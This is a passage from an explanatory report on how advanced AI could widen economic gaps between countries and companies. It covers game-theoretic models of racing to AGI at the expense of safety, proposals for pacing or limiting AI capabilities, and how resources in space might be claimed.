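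Even without such an effort, copying might be too slow to help. If a follower needs a year to learn how a new machine works and start making it, the follower stays a year behind. The leader would then be twice as rich if output doubled every year, and 64 times as rich if it doubled every two months. Copying keeps the gap from widening only if it speeds up as much as growth does.

A follower seems likely to keep up by copying the leader's machines if it has nearly the same AI, because a system that can design a machine from scratch should be able to copy one even faster. It seems unlikely to keep up if it has to rely on human engineers, who might spend a year copying a machine that was obsolete within months. Whether followers can keep up therefore depends heavily on whether the leader sells access to its best AI and, if it doesn't, on how soon others can build something comparable.

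Fast growth must also end eventually. When the leading country reached the limits of technology, the others would catch up, unless it had used its lead to claim most of the resources in space (discussed in a later section).

### Would an alliance hold together?

If a group outgrew the rest of the world, it would set a precedent for some of its members to do the same to the others. For example, if 100 people each controlled 1% of the world economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, but 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc.

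Forethought replies that a common ideology might hold a bloc together, or that its members might use AI to make promises they couldn't break. Some members might take the risk anyway, as people who stage coups do. If a single country is in the lead, its government can stop any part of it from breaking away.

These replies are more convincing for a single country than for the present American alliance. The alliance has 50.5% of world output, so it would lose its majority if Australia left. Any member could therefore demand better terms, and the other side would have good reason to offer that member more than the alliance does.

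Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest if it made a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. It is much less clear whether any country would try, since many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies, and themselves, for the sake of dominance.

### Could a single company do it?

A company may find it easier than a country to avoid sales that help its rivals, because it has one management. Forethought imagines a developer that gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research first and then buying most of the world's compute. Once AI did nearly all cognitive work, the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour. It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, and the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of it.

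No company could buy so much, but it might be able to grow it. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of machines, and its rivals need another nine months to catch up in AI. If its machines can double their number every month, it ends up with

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion.

With a doubling time of one year, it would have only $1.7 trillion.

Forethought expects a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, so it thinks the company would probably fail. In a later note, it calls success more plausible than it first thought, because the company's AI would keep improving before rivals caught up, and better AI might design machines that multiply faster.

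Energy would be a serious obstacle. Another $512 trillion of machines would more than double the world's capital stock, and with today's technology the energy supply would have to grow roughly in proportion. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, American energy production couldn't double within two years of full automation even if all output beyond current consumption went into investment. The company would therefore need radically new technology, such as nanotechnology or very cheap solar panels that multiply in weeks. It would also need the government not to step in, although factories on that scale could soon produce more weapons than any army has.

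### When an early lead lasts

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models whether an early lead grows or fades. The model has a leader and a follower. It tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI (x), in how widely they use it (z), and in hardware. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the first two gaps change as follows:

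dx/dt = −a·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x − d·z

Here a and d measure how quickly copying and competition close each gap. β measures how much wider use improves the AI, for example by supplying data, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. If a and d are positive, the lead grows when

β·ρ > a·d.

With a and d both at 0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years if the other gap had no effect on it. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the lead grows.

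A lead can also reinforce itself in two other ways. In an intelligence explosion, a is negative, so the gap in quality widens by itself. When hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on chips, which let it use more AI, learn from that use and earn still more.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with the uncertain numbers drawn at random from wide ranges. The shortest and longest head starts gave these results:

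| Head start | Investment responds | Lead fades | Lead grows, but to less than 100-fold | Leader becomes 100 times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |

These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose. The leader became 100 times as rich in 2,024 simulations, 1,942 of which included an intelligence explosion. Because −a ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, about five eighths of all simulations, or 2,500, must have included one. The leader therefore became 100 times as rich in about 78% of the simulations with an intelligence explosion, but in only about 5% of those without. The upper end of the range for −a is based partly on a guess that a quarter of the extra speed in software progress would stay with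 the leader after others had copied what they could.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One option combined strict limits on the leader's access to advanced chips with measures to slow its data centre construction. At medium strength, this prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of cases with one. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully.

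The model assumes that countries do not trade goods and that a wide gap between them closes no faster, in proportion, than a narrow one. If followers copied more when they were further behind, a growing lead would eventually level off, though it might be very large by then.

### Why poor countries have been able to catch up

Most countries have no leading AI developer, and many are still poor. Poor countries that caught up in the past did so largely by moving underused workers into more productive jobs. In the 1950s the economist Arthur Lewis described countries whose farms had more workers than they needed. New factories could hire these workers without reducing the harvest or raising wages much, so profits stayed high and paid for more factories.

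The Cobb-Douglas function shows why investors were interested in countries with little capital per worker. With α at one third, a country with the same technology as a rich one but an eighth as much capital per worker offers four times the return on a new machine, because there are more workers per machine. Under full automation, including physical work, output in both countries is AK (technology times capital), so a new machine earns the same return in either place and a large workforce no longer attracts investment.

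Trammell and Patel expect catch-up growth to end for this reason. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could erode poor countries' advantage in cheap labour and lower the price of their exports relative to their imports. Poor countries could still copy better technology, and those with plenty of sunlight or minerals might attract machines. But much of the income from those machines would go to their owners, many of them abroad.

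It's also unclear how much poor countries were catching up before AI. In *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, the economists Dev Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur (2021) found that poor countries had been catching up slowly since the mid-1990s. The three have since changed their minds and reopened the question in *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian 2026).

### What a ten-year delay would cost

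Output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) uses this example to argue that poor countries could again fall behind even if AI eventually reaches them.

It gives four reasons to expect a delay:

- More of their output comes from physical work such as farming and mining, which AI will probably automate later than office work.
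- They have less money for expensive machines and pay higher interest on loans.
- Their wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves $15,000 if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle, but loses $48,000 if it replaces a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi.
- They often lack reliable electricity, experienced managers and existing factories that could use the robots.

A technical note by the same author, Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, turns the effect of costs into a formula:

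delay = time for machine costs to halve × log2(cost disadvantage).

If machines cost ten times as much relative to labour in a poor country as in a rich one, and machine costs halve every three years, the delay is about ten years. Past delays were a little shorter. The slowest countries got the internet about six years after the fastest, and mobile phones about eight years after. But poor countries also used new technologies less once they had them, so ten years seems reasonable.

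In the central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, as machines take over all work, physical work included. Poor countries get the same 16-point increase ten years later. By year 25 their incomes are lower than they would have been without the delay by a factor of

e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5.

The 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China now produce about $4,200 each per year. Under the model's settings, that would rise to about $22,000 with the delay, which is about five times today's level but only a fifth of the roughly $108,000 they would produce without it.

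The size of the gap depends on the length of the delay and on how much work machines take over:

| Share of remaining human tasks automated | Final growth rate | Gap with a 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 75% | 12.1% | 1.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 7.5-fold |
| 100% | 18% | 2.2-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |

Latham-Proença points out that the bottom right corner is the least plausible, because cheaper machines would both speed up growth and shorten the delay. If machine costs halved every year and a half instead of every three years, the ten-year delay would shrink to five. Growth would then have to rise by 32 percentage points instead of 16 to open the same fivefold gap.

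Once both groups of countries are growing at the same rate, the gap stops widening, but nothing in the model closes it. It would close if growth in the leading economies slowed first, while poor countries were still booming, or if poor countries began to grow faster than the leaders. Coefficient Giving thinks the second would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy for free, instead of from machines that somebody has to buy.

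The model assumes that every country eventually gets the full benefit, which may be too optimistic. Electricity still hasn't reached everyone, more than a century after rich countries adopted it. The model also leaves out trade, foreign investment and migration, which could make the gap wider or narrower.

### Rich countries without leading AI companies

Countries such as Germany and Japan have more to lose. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, that they could remain comfortable by today's standards but fall so far behind that they lose nearly all influence over the countries that use AI best. They would also lack a domestic AI industry to tax.

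Latecomers aren't guaranteed access to the best AI. American developers may serve trusted American customers first because they are short of compute, worried about misuse or afraid that rivals will copy their models. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a Claude Mythos model in April 2026, it initially included none outside the United States. By late May, according to Leicht, a few American firms had a two-month head start.

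At today's growth rates, a two-month lead amounts to less than half a percent of output. But in cyberwarfare or financial trading, where each side's AI competes directly with the other's, even a small advantage could decide who wins.

Leicht thinks these countries are most likely to fall behind permanently if they respond by protecting their own AI industries. Firms that had to use worse AI would become less competitive, and would then need protection too. Taiwan and South Korea sheltered young industries and later opened them to competition, but their economies were growing faster than the rest of the world. A country that sheltered from an AI boom would have to reopen to competitors that had been growing faster than its own firms.

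*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), an earlier RAND study, gives some idea of how much growth a country could lose by holding back. It compares an economy where AI can replace workers and researchers with one where it only assists them. On average, the first grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster and is 3.6 times as large as the second by 2045. A few extreme simulations raise these averages. The median difference in growth is 2.6 points, which would make the first economy about 1.7 times as large after 20 years.

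Leicht also gives reasons why the gap might not be permanent. The benefits of past technologies eventually spread to countries that learned to use them well. Governments can speed this up with policies like Denmark's, which let firms dismiss workers easily but give those workers generous temporary benefits and retraining.

Some countries also have things that AI developers need. They can offer land and electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the AI that runs there. The United States would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose computing power that its companies had already paid for. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes advanced memory chips and Taiwan makes processors. Germany, Italy and Japan have skilled manufacturers who could build the robots and other machines that AI systems design.

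Leicht accepts that none of these advantages will last forever, but they could pay for the search for the next one. The data centre deals look less secure than the chip industry, since a developer could keep its best model at home and run a weaker one abroad. ASML's customers have no other supplier until somebody, perhaps with the help of AI, builds an equally good machine. Most poor countries have nothing comparable to offer, except perhaps the minerals the machines are made from.

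## What being ahead is worth, and how that shapes the race

How hard companies and countries race depends on the value of position, which is how much more they expect to gain from leading than from following. If a lab expects to earn $100 billion as the leader and $90 billion as the runner-up, being first is worth only $10 billion to it, even though it expects to earn far more than that either way. If it expects to earn nothing as the runner-up, being first is worth the full $100 billion, and the lab has ten times as much reason to hurry.

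### What a lead can buy

A lead can bring profit, bargaining power, security and influence over lasting rules. The profit could be enormous. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling AI a "glittering prize" worth trillions of dollars a year. But competition would pass much of that money to customers and compute suppliers, so being first is very profitable only until another company has a similar model.

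Anyone who has something others need has bargaining power, not only the leader in AI. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have considerable power early in an intelligence explosion, because they supply chips and the machines that make them.

How much security a lead provides depends on what the rival would do if it were ahead. A government would lose little by coming second if it trusted its rival to leave it alone, but would expect to lose power if it thought the rival would overthrow it.

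The last source is influence over rules that might never change. Whoever builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, has to decide whose orders it follows. Forethought thinks that decision could lock in the balance of power indefinitely.

### Temporary leads and decisive ones

Most leads don't last, because rivals can copy AI, steal it or discover the same methods themselves, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes. A lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader can use it to stop others from catching up. That might happen if the leader claims resources in space before anyone else can reach them, or if its AI systems soon do more than 99% of the world's work.

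Even a small chance of permanent dominance can account for most of the value of being ahead. Suppose a temporary lead is worth $200 billion and permanent dominance $100 trillion. A 2% chance of turning the lead into permanent dominance adds $2 trillion in expected value, ten times the value of the temporary lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who found it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

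### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves every team with 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. The difference, e, is labelled "enmity" in the paper, but it also measures how much being first is worth.

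Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with full precautions. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, which is worth 0.01. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which costs 0.005. Cutting safety therefore pays, and the other team has the same incentive. With n teams, they stop cutting when the gain, s · e/μ, equals the cost, 1/n:

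s = μ / (e · n).

If this gives a number above 1, all teams take full precautions. For two teams with μ at 1, the results are:

| Value of position (e) | Safety each team chooses | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff per team | Payoff if both took full precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 67% | 33% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, both teams would be twice as well off if both were careful, but neither gains by being careful alone.

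Extra teams make the race more dangerous. With e at 1, five teams would raise the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%. The exception is when teams know their own capability and it matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

Knowing more about the teams' progress also adds danger. If capability matters twice as much as in the example (μ is 2), two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's take full precautions. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team cuts safety to compensate. It rises to 42% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. In that case the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

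This result bears on OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish internal scores for its models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the model of the race, that would make the race more dangerous. But the teams in that model can't make agreements, and real teams would struggle to agree on limits without knowing how far everyone had got.

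### When racing defeats itself

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) drops that assumption. Two countries each choose to race or to pause, and a country that wins by racing has an 85% chance of keeping control of its AI. A winner that keeps control gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries lose C.

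Suppose the loser gets nothing (W is 1) and a country that races beats one that pauses nine times in ten. The formula then gives these expected payoffs:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Rival pauses: pause or race | Rival races: pause or race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 or 0.63 | −0.04 or 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5 | 0.50 or 0.09 | −0.58 or −0.33 | Do the same as the rival |
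| 25 | 0.50 or −2.61 | −3.28 or −3.33 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When C is below about 2, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would prefer that neither did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies as being in the same position. More than 1,200 of their employees signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. When C is between about 2 and 22, each country would rather pause if it could trust the other to pause too.

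*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the gains from winning, and that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race. Judging by the table, whether leaders see the race as a prisoner's dilemma seems to depend a lot on how bad they think a loss of control would be. A leader who believed that only other people's AI could go wrong would see it that way, even if everyone else saw a shared danger.

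Investors facing an uncertain, irreversible decision usually do well to wait for more information. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that waiting loses much of its value when the first to move gains a large advantage. If leaders regard second place as infinitely bad, no finite risk of disaster will persuade them to wait.

A country that gets close to a decisive advantage may also provoke an attack. A nuclear power that expected to be helpless within months would have reason to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres while it still could. That motive gets stronger as the advantage becomes more decisive, so a growing lead can put the leading country in more danger.

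*The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that even the winner of a race should expect to lose, because capabilities improve faster than anyone can check their safety. This is plausible if the race is close, but a leader who is far ahead could slow down near the end. Forethought recommends a large lead partly for this reason, although it also warns that a single powerful leader could become an autocrat.

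### A sure share or a gamble on everything

Rivals who can't trust each other might still prefer to split the prize, depending partly on how they value very large gains.

Suppose two rivals each have an even chance of winning everything, and the loser keeps its present wealth. For someone who gains as much from each doubling of wealth as from the last (logarithmic utility), wealth matters less and less as it grows. If everything amounts to 100 times their present wealth, they would be just as happy with ten times their present wealth for certain. Someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity would want about half of the total:

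| Everything, as a multiple of present wealth | Sure share that matches the gamble, logarithmic | Sure share, proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | about 50% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 0.003% | 50% |

People with logarithmic utility therefore find it easier to agree as the prize gets bigger. Forethought similarly argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. But the two are equally good for someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity. A person who wanted to create as many happy lives as possible might see it that way, since the thousandth galaxy they acquired could hold as many happy lives as the first.

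If racing could destroy the prize, even the favourite has a reason to make a deal. Suppose a race carries a 20% risk of disaster, and the favourite has an 80% chance of winning if disaster is avoided. The favourite then has a 64% chance of winning everything and the rival has a 16% chance, so both gain from a deal that gives the favourite more than 64% of the prize and the rival more than 16%. The deal fails if both think they are the favourite, because each then demands at least 64%.

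Status is harder to share than resources. A ruler who mainly wants to be more powerful than a rival gains nothing from an increase in total resources, because the ranking stays the same. Forethought expects most current leaders, including those of the United States and China, to avoid gambling on a new world order, since they are already on top. That seems reasonable for governments, but less so for company founders who got rich by making huge bets.

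### Promises to share the prize

A believable promise to share the prize gives teams less reason to fear coming second. In the two-team example with e at 1, suppose each team promises to give the other a third of the prize if it wins. Neither would then have any reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to zero.

Suppose instead that each team intends to keep its promise but thinks the other is only 50% likely to do so. Each now expects a sixth of the prize if it loses, and the risk rises back to 33%.

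Rivals can reasonably doubt a promise that must be kept when the winner may no longer need anyone's cooperation. OpenAI's charter, for example, commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, which gives a rival little to rely on.

One solution is to hand over the share in advance. If two countries each own half of a single AGI project, neither can lose the race to the other, and the number of teams falls. A later section compares designs for shared ownership. Each side can also keep control of something the other needs, such as the supply of chips.

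Forethought also suggests making many small promises instead of one large one. The United States could pledge to build only a certain number of power stations each year, and China could do the same for as long as the United States kept its pledge. Economists call this an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation is easier because each side can punish cheating in the next round.

The threat of punishment deters cheating only if other countries can still punish the cheater when they catch it. If output doubled every two months, a country that cheated unnoticed for a year could get so far ahead that it never faced any punishment. Fast growth therefore makes quick detection much more important.

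Forethought suggests that China might even let the United States go first in return for a share of the benefits and a guarantee of its own sovereignty. China would find that promise hard to believe, because it would have to give up its own programme before it could tell whether the United States would keep its word. For now, the two governments are far from such a deal. In October 2026 President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

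### Agreed limits on capability

A common limit on research slows every lab without shrinking the prize for being ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three labs that take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of compute they spend on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. If only one lab slowed down, the others would only partly match its slowdown.

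In the same model, a prize for arriving first makes a lab less willing to delay for safety. Without the prize, a lab would accept a month's delay to cut the risk from 75% to 74.8%, but with it, the risk would have to fall to 72.8% or less. However, Gan set the strength of the prize so that labs would race at an assumed speed, and took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model therefore shows what would follow if labs raced for the prize, but isn't evidence that they do.

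In September 2026, six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, because the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed.

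Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

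They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) replies for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses what models learn in the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches them to write code and solve science problems. Labs could stay under the limit while putting more effort into that stage.

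Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best ones (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, since labs would move researchers and chips to whatever the limit didn't cover.

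A fixed ceiling on capabilities also hurts the leader most, because followers can catch up while the leader waits. A limit on the rate of progress would let everyone keep their place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes limiting the rate, and says this could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's self-interest doesn't make his proposal wrong, but it gives followers a reason to refuse it.

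Amodei's plan is stronger on verification. He wants every leading company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have, and has committed Anthropic to doing this even if others don't. He also says some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

The most detailed plan is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In "Plan A", the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with the slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year.

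Plan A tries to expose cheating and remove the incentive for it. Companies publish everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Axios' *First look*. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous, but Plan A also gives rivals the methods, which removes much of the lead. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, labs would slow to the same pace as under a common limit. Gan adds that in practice, publication is late and incomplete, and it reaches foreign rivals.

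The plan in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* also includes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which each side could disable the other's AI chips. A country that broke the agreement would risk losing its compute before it could win.

As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the world would use the extra decade to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Much of the remaining danger would come from what the two governments couldn't see. Neither could disable a secret data centre, and published research might help someone find a method that needed few chips.

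## How resources in space might be claimed and divided

The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and nobody owns the energy that misses Earth. A country that could collect the Sun's whole output would have about 20 trillion times as much energy as people use now, enough for about 44 doublings of energy use. On Earth, waste heat might stop growth after about seven doublings.

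The number of galaxies that people could ever reach or affect is about 20 billion, according to a paper by Toby Ord. *If the stars were given out today* uses this figure and assumes that each galaxy has 100 billion stars. An equal division among 8.2 billion people would give each person about 12 stars in the Milky Way and two and a half other galaxies.

| Region | Time for light to get there from Earth | What it contains |
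|---|---|---|
| The solar system, out to Neptune | about 4 hours | 2.2 billion times Earth's sunlight |
| Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system | 4.4 years | 3 stars |
| The Milky Way | up to about 75,000 years | at least 100 billion stars |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | hundreds of billions of stars |
| All reachable galaxies | up to billions of years | about 20 billion galaxies |

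Distance limits what a government can control. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, as they did between England and Australia in the 19th century. By that standard, one government could run the solar system but not even the nearest star system, because a message there and its reply would take almost nine years.

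### How a temporary lead could become permanent

Forethought argues that a country far ahead on Earth could take the solar system's unclaimed resources while it still had the lead, and so keep its rivals from catching up. If it produced 90% of world output and took 90% of the Sun's energy, it would have nine times as much energy as all its rivals together, even after they had learned everything it knew. Forethought thinks a single company might be able to do the same.

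This argument requires only that countries take space resources in proportion to their output and keep what they take. A country with 60% of world output would then end up with 60% of the solar system's resources, which is a permanent majority but not domination.

A much more important question, which Forethought leaves open, is whether a country with 60% of output could take over 90% of the solar system. Rivals who expected the leader to dominate them afterwards would have strong reason to resist, and some have nuclear weapons. The leader might reassure them with a believable promise to respect their sovereignty, or it might get so far ahead in space that they couldn't stop it.

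A leader with 60% of output on Earth would need a head start of about 2.6 doublings to take 90% of the resources in space. This estimate assumes that the leader and everyone else each start a space industry in proportion to their output on Earth, that both industries double equally fast, and that each side keeps whatever it reaches first. Without a head start, the leader's industry would be 1.5 times as large as everyone else's combined. It would have to be nine times as large to take 90% of the resources, which requires a sixfold gain, or about 2.6 doublings.

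| Leader's share of world output | Head start needed, in doublings | If industry doubles every year | If it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.8 | 4.8 years | 10 months |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.2 years | 6 months |
| 60% | 2.6 | 2.6 years | 5 months |
| 75% | 1.6 | 1.6 years | 3 months |

An early start matters more than a large economy when claiming resources in space. If industry doubles every year, a leader that raises its share of output from 50% to 60% saves only about seven months.

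The race would also be long. Going from one gigawatt of solar power in space to the Sun's whole output takes about 58 doublings. If each doubling took a year, the other countries would have decades to copy the leader's machines, bargain or attack. If each took two months, they would have less than ten years. A country with 60% of output therefore seems unlikely to take 90% of the solar system unless its industry doubles very quickly or it can stop its rivals from leaving Earth.

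One reader, in the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, guesses that growth on Earth leaves enough room for a leader to gain a decisive advantage without going to space. That fits the hyperbolic model described earlier. If the guess is right, space would matter mainly because it made the leader's advantage permanent.

### Orbits, experience and factories in space

Companies already compete for orbits around Earth. Governments file requests on their behalf with the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and later applicants generally have to avoid interfering with earlier ones. Phenomenal World (2026) argues that private companies seeking monopoly power have weakened this process. In the United States, licences for low orbits have become longer, faster to obtain and easier to transfer. In 2002, the Federal Communications Commission extended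 satellite licences from 10 years to 15.

These rights are weaker than property because they expire, and operators that launch too few satellites by set deadlines lose part of what they requested. Low orbits also receive hardly any of the Sun's energy. They would matter in a race mainly because everything launched from Earth has to pass through them. A country with enough armed satellites there could stop its rivals from reaching space, though the rivals would probably treat that as an act of war.

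Experience might be a more lasting advantage. An AI system could perhaps design a mining robot in an afternoon, but a trip to Mars takes more than half a year, and good launch dates come only every 26 months. A country that had already made three trips would know things its rivals couldn't learn by thinking faster. Rivals also couldn't buy a machine working on an asteroid and take it apart. But they could practise on the Moon, which is only three days away, and spies could steal designs on Earth.

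The largest advantage would come from industry in space that can grow without further launches from Earth. Suppose one country lands 1,000 tons of machines on the Moon, and these build copies of themselves from lunar rock, doubling every year. After ten years, the country has about a million tons. A rival that launches 10,000 tons of ordinary equipment every year has 100,000 tons by then. The rival could catch up only by building self-copying machines that multiplied faster, or by destroying the leader's.

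*3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how a country might expand in space without being stopped. It would already have mines and factories there, would invest sums that other countries considered ridiculous, and would expand slowly and secretly while they were busy trying to survive. The expansion probably couldn't stay secret for long, because rivals can see launches and telescopes can detect the heat from large factories. A small base would also be easy to attack, and even a large one might not be safe from Earth. The same discussion suggests that a much more intelligent AI on Earth could defeat a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

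### Why speed matters more between the stars

A head start of a few years matters little outside the solar system, because a faster probe can overtake one that left earlier. To reach a star 1,000 light years away, a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light could leave a century after one travelling at 90% and still arrive first. To reach Andromeda, it could leave 250,000 years later.

However, accelerating a probe to 99% of the speed of light takes nearly five times as much energy as accelerating it to 90%, and reaching 99.9% takes three and a half times as much as reaching 99%. If everyone kept whatever they reached first, rivals might launch faster and faster probes, wasting much of the energy of the stars they settled. Forethought is unsure how much energy they could waste this way, but warns that such a race would favour people who only want to acquire and consume.

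A modest probe for every galaxy would cost surprisingly little. Suppose each weighs one ton and travels at 99% of the speed of light, and only 1% of the energy used to launch it goes into its motion. Sending one to each of the 20 billion galaxies would then take about 33 days of the Sun's output. A country with 1% of that output could do it in about nine years. (This leaves out the energy that the probes need to slow down, which could be large.)

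A country with 90% of the solar system wouldn't automatically get 90% of the galaxies. To take them all, it would have to stop everyone else's probes before they left the solar system.

### What space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basic law on claims in space. Article II bans "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Article VI makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space, so most lawyers think a company can't own part of the Moon either.

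The treaty is less clear about material that someone digs up and takes away. The United States passed a law in 2015 that treats space resources much like fish, which a crew can own without owning the sea. American citizens may own, use and sell what they extract from an asteroid, though not the asteroid itself. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws in 2017, 2019 and 2021.

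| Agreement | Position on resources | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | No national appropriation; no explicit rule on extracted material | More than 115 countries, including the United States, China and Russia |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | The solar system's natural resources outside Earth are the common heritage of mankind; members are to set up a joint system for using them and sharing the benefits | 17 countries since Saudi Arabia left in January 2024; not the United States, China or Russia |
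| Artemis Accords (2020) | Extracting resources is not in itself appropriation; operators can announce "safety zones" around their work | About 60 countries by early 2026, led by the United States; not China or Russia |

The Moon Agreement comes closest to a rule for dividing resources in space, but the countries most able to use them never joined it. The Artemis Accords have far more support but aren't legally binding. Tricco and Leaua, in *AI space race regulations required*, call the Accords the most significant effort in recent years and see little political will to negotiate a new treaty.

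The diplomats who wrote these texts did not anticipate anyone using most of the Sun's energy. Satellites already collect sunlight without claiming any territory, and a country could argue that a trillion collectors would do the same. Others could reply that taking nearly all the sunlight counts as appropriation by use, and that the treaty requires countries to take account of each other's interests. No court could force a country that was far ahead to accept this argument.

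A country can leave the Outer Space Treaty with one year's notice. When the treaty took effect in 1967, a year was a short time to build a space programme. If space industry doubled every two months, a country could expand its own 64-fold during the notice period.

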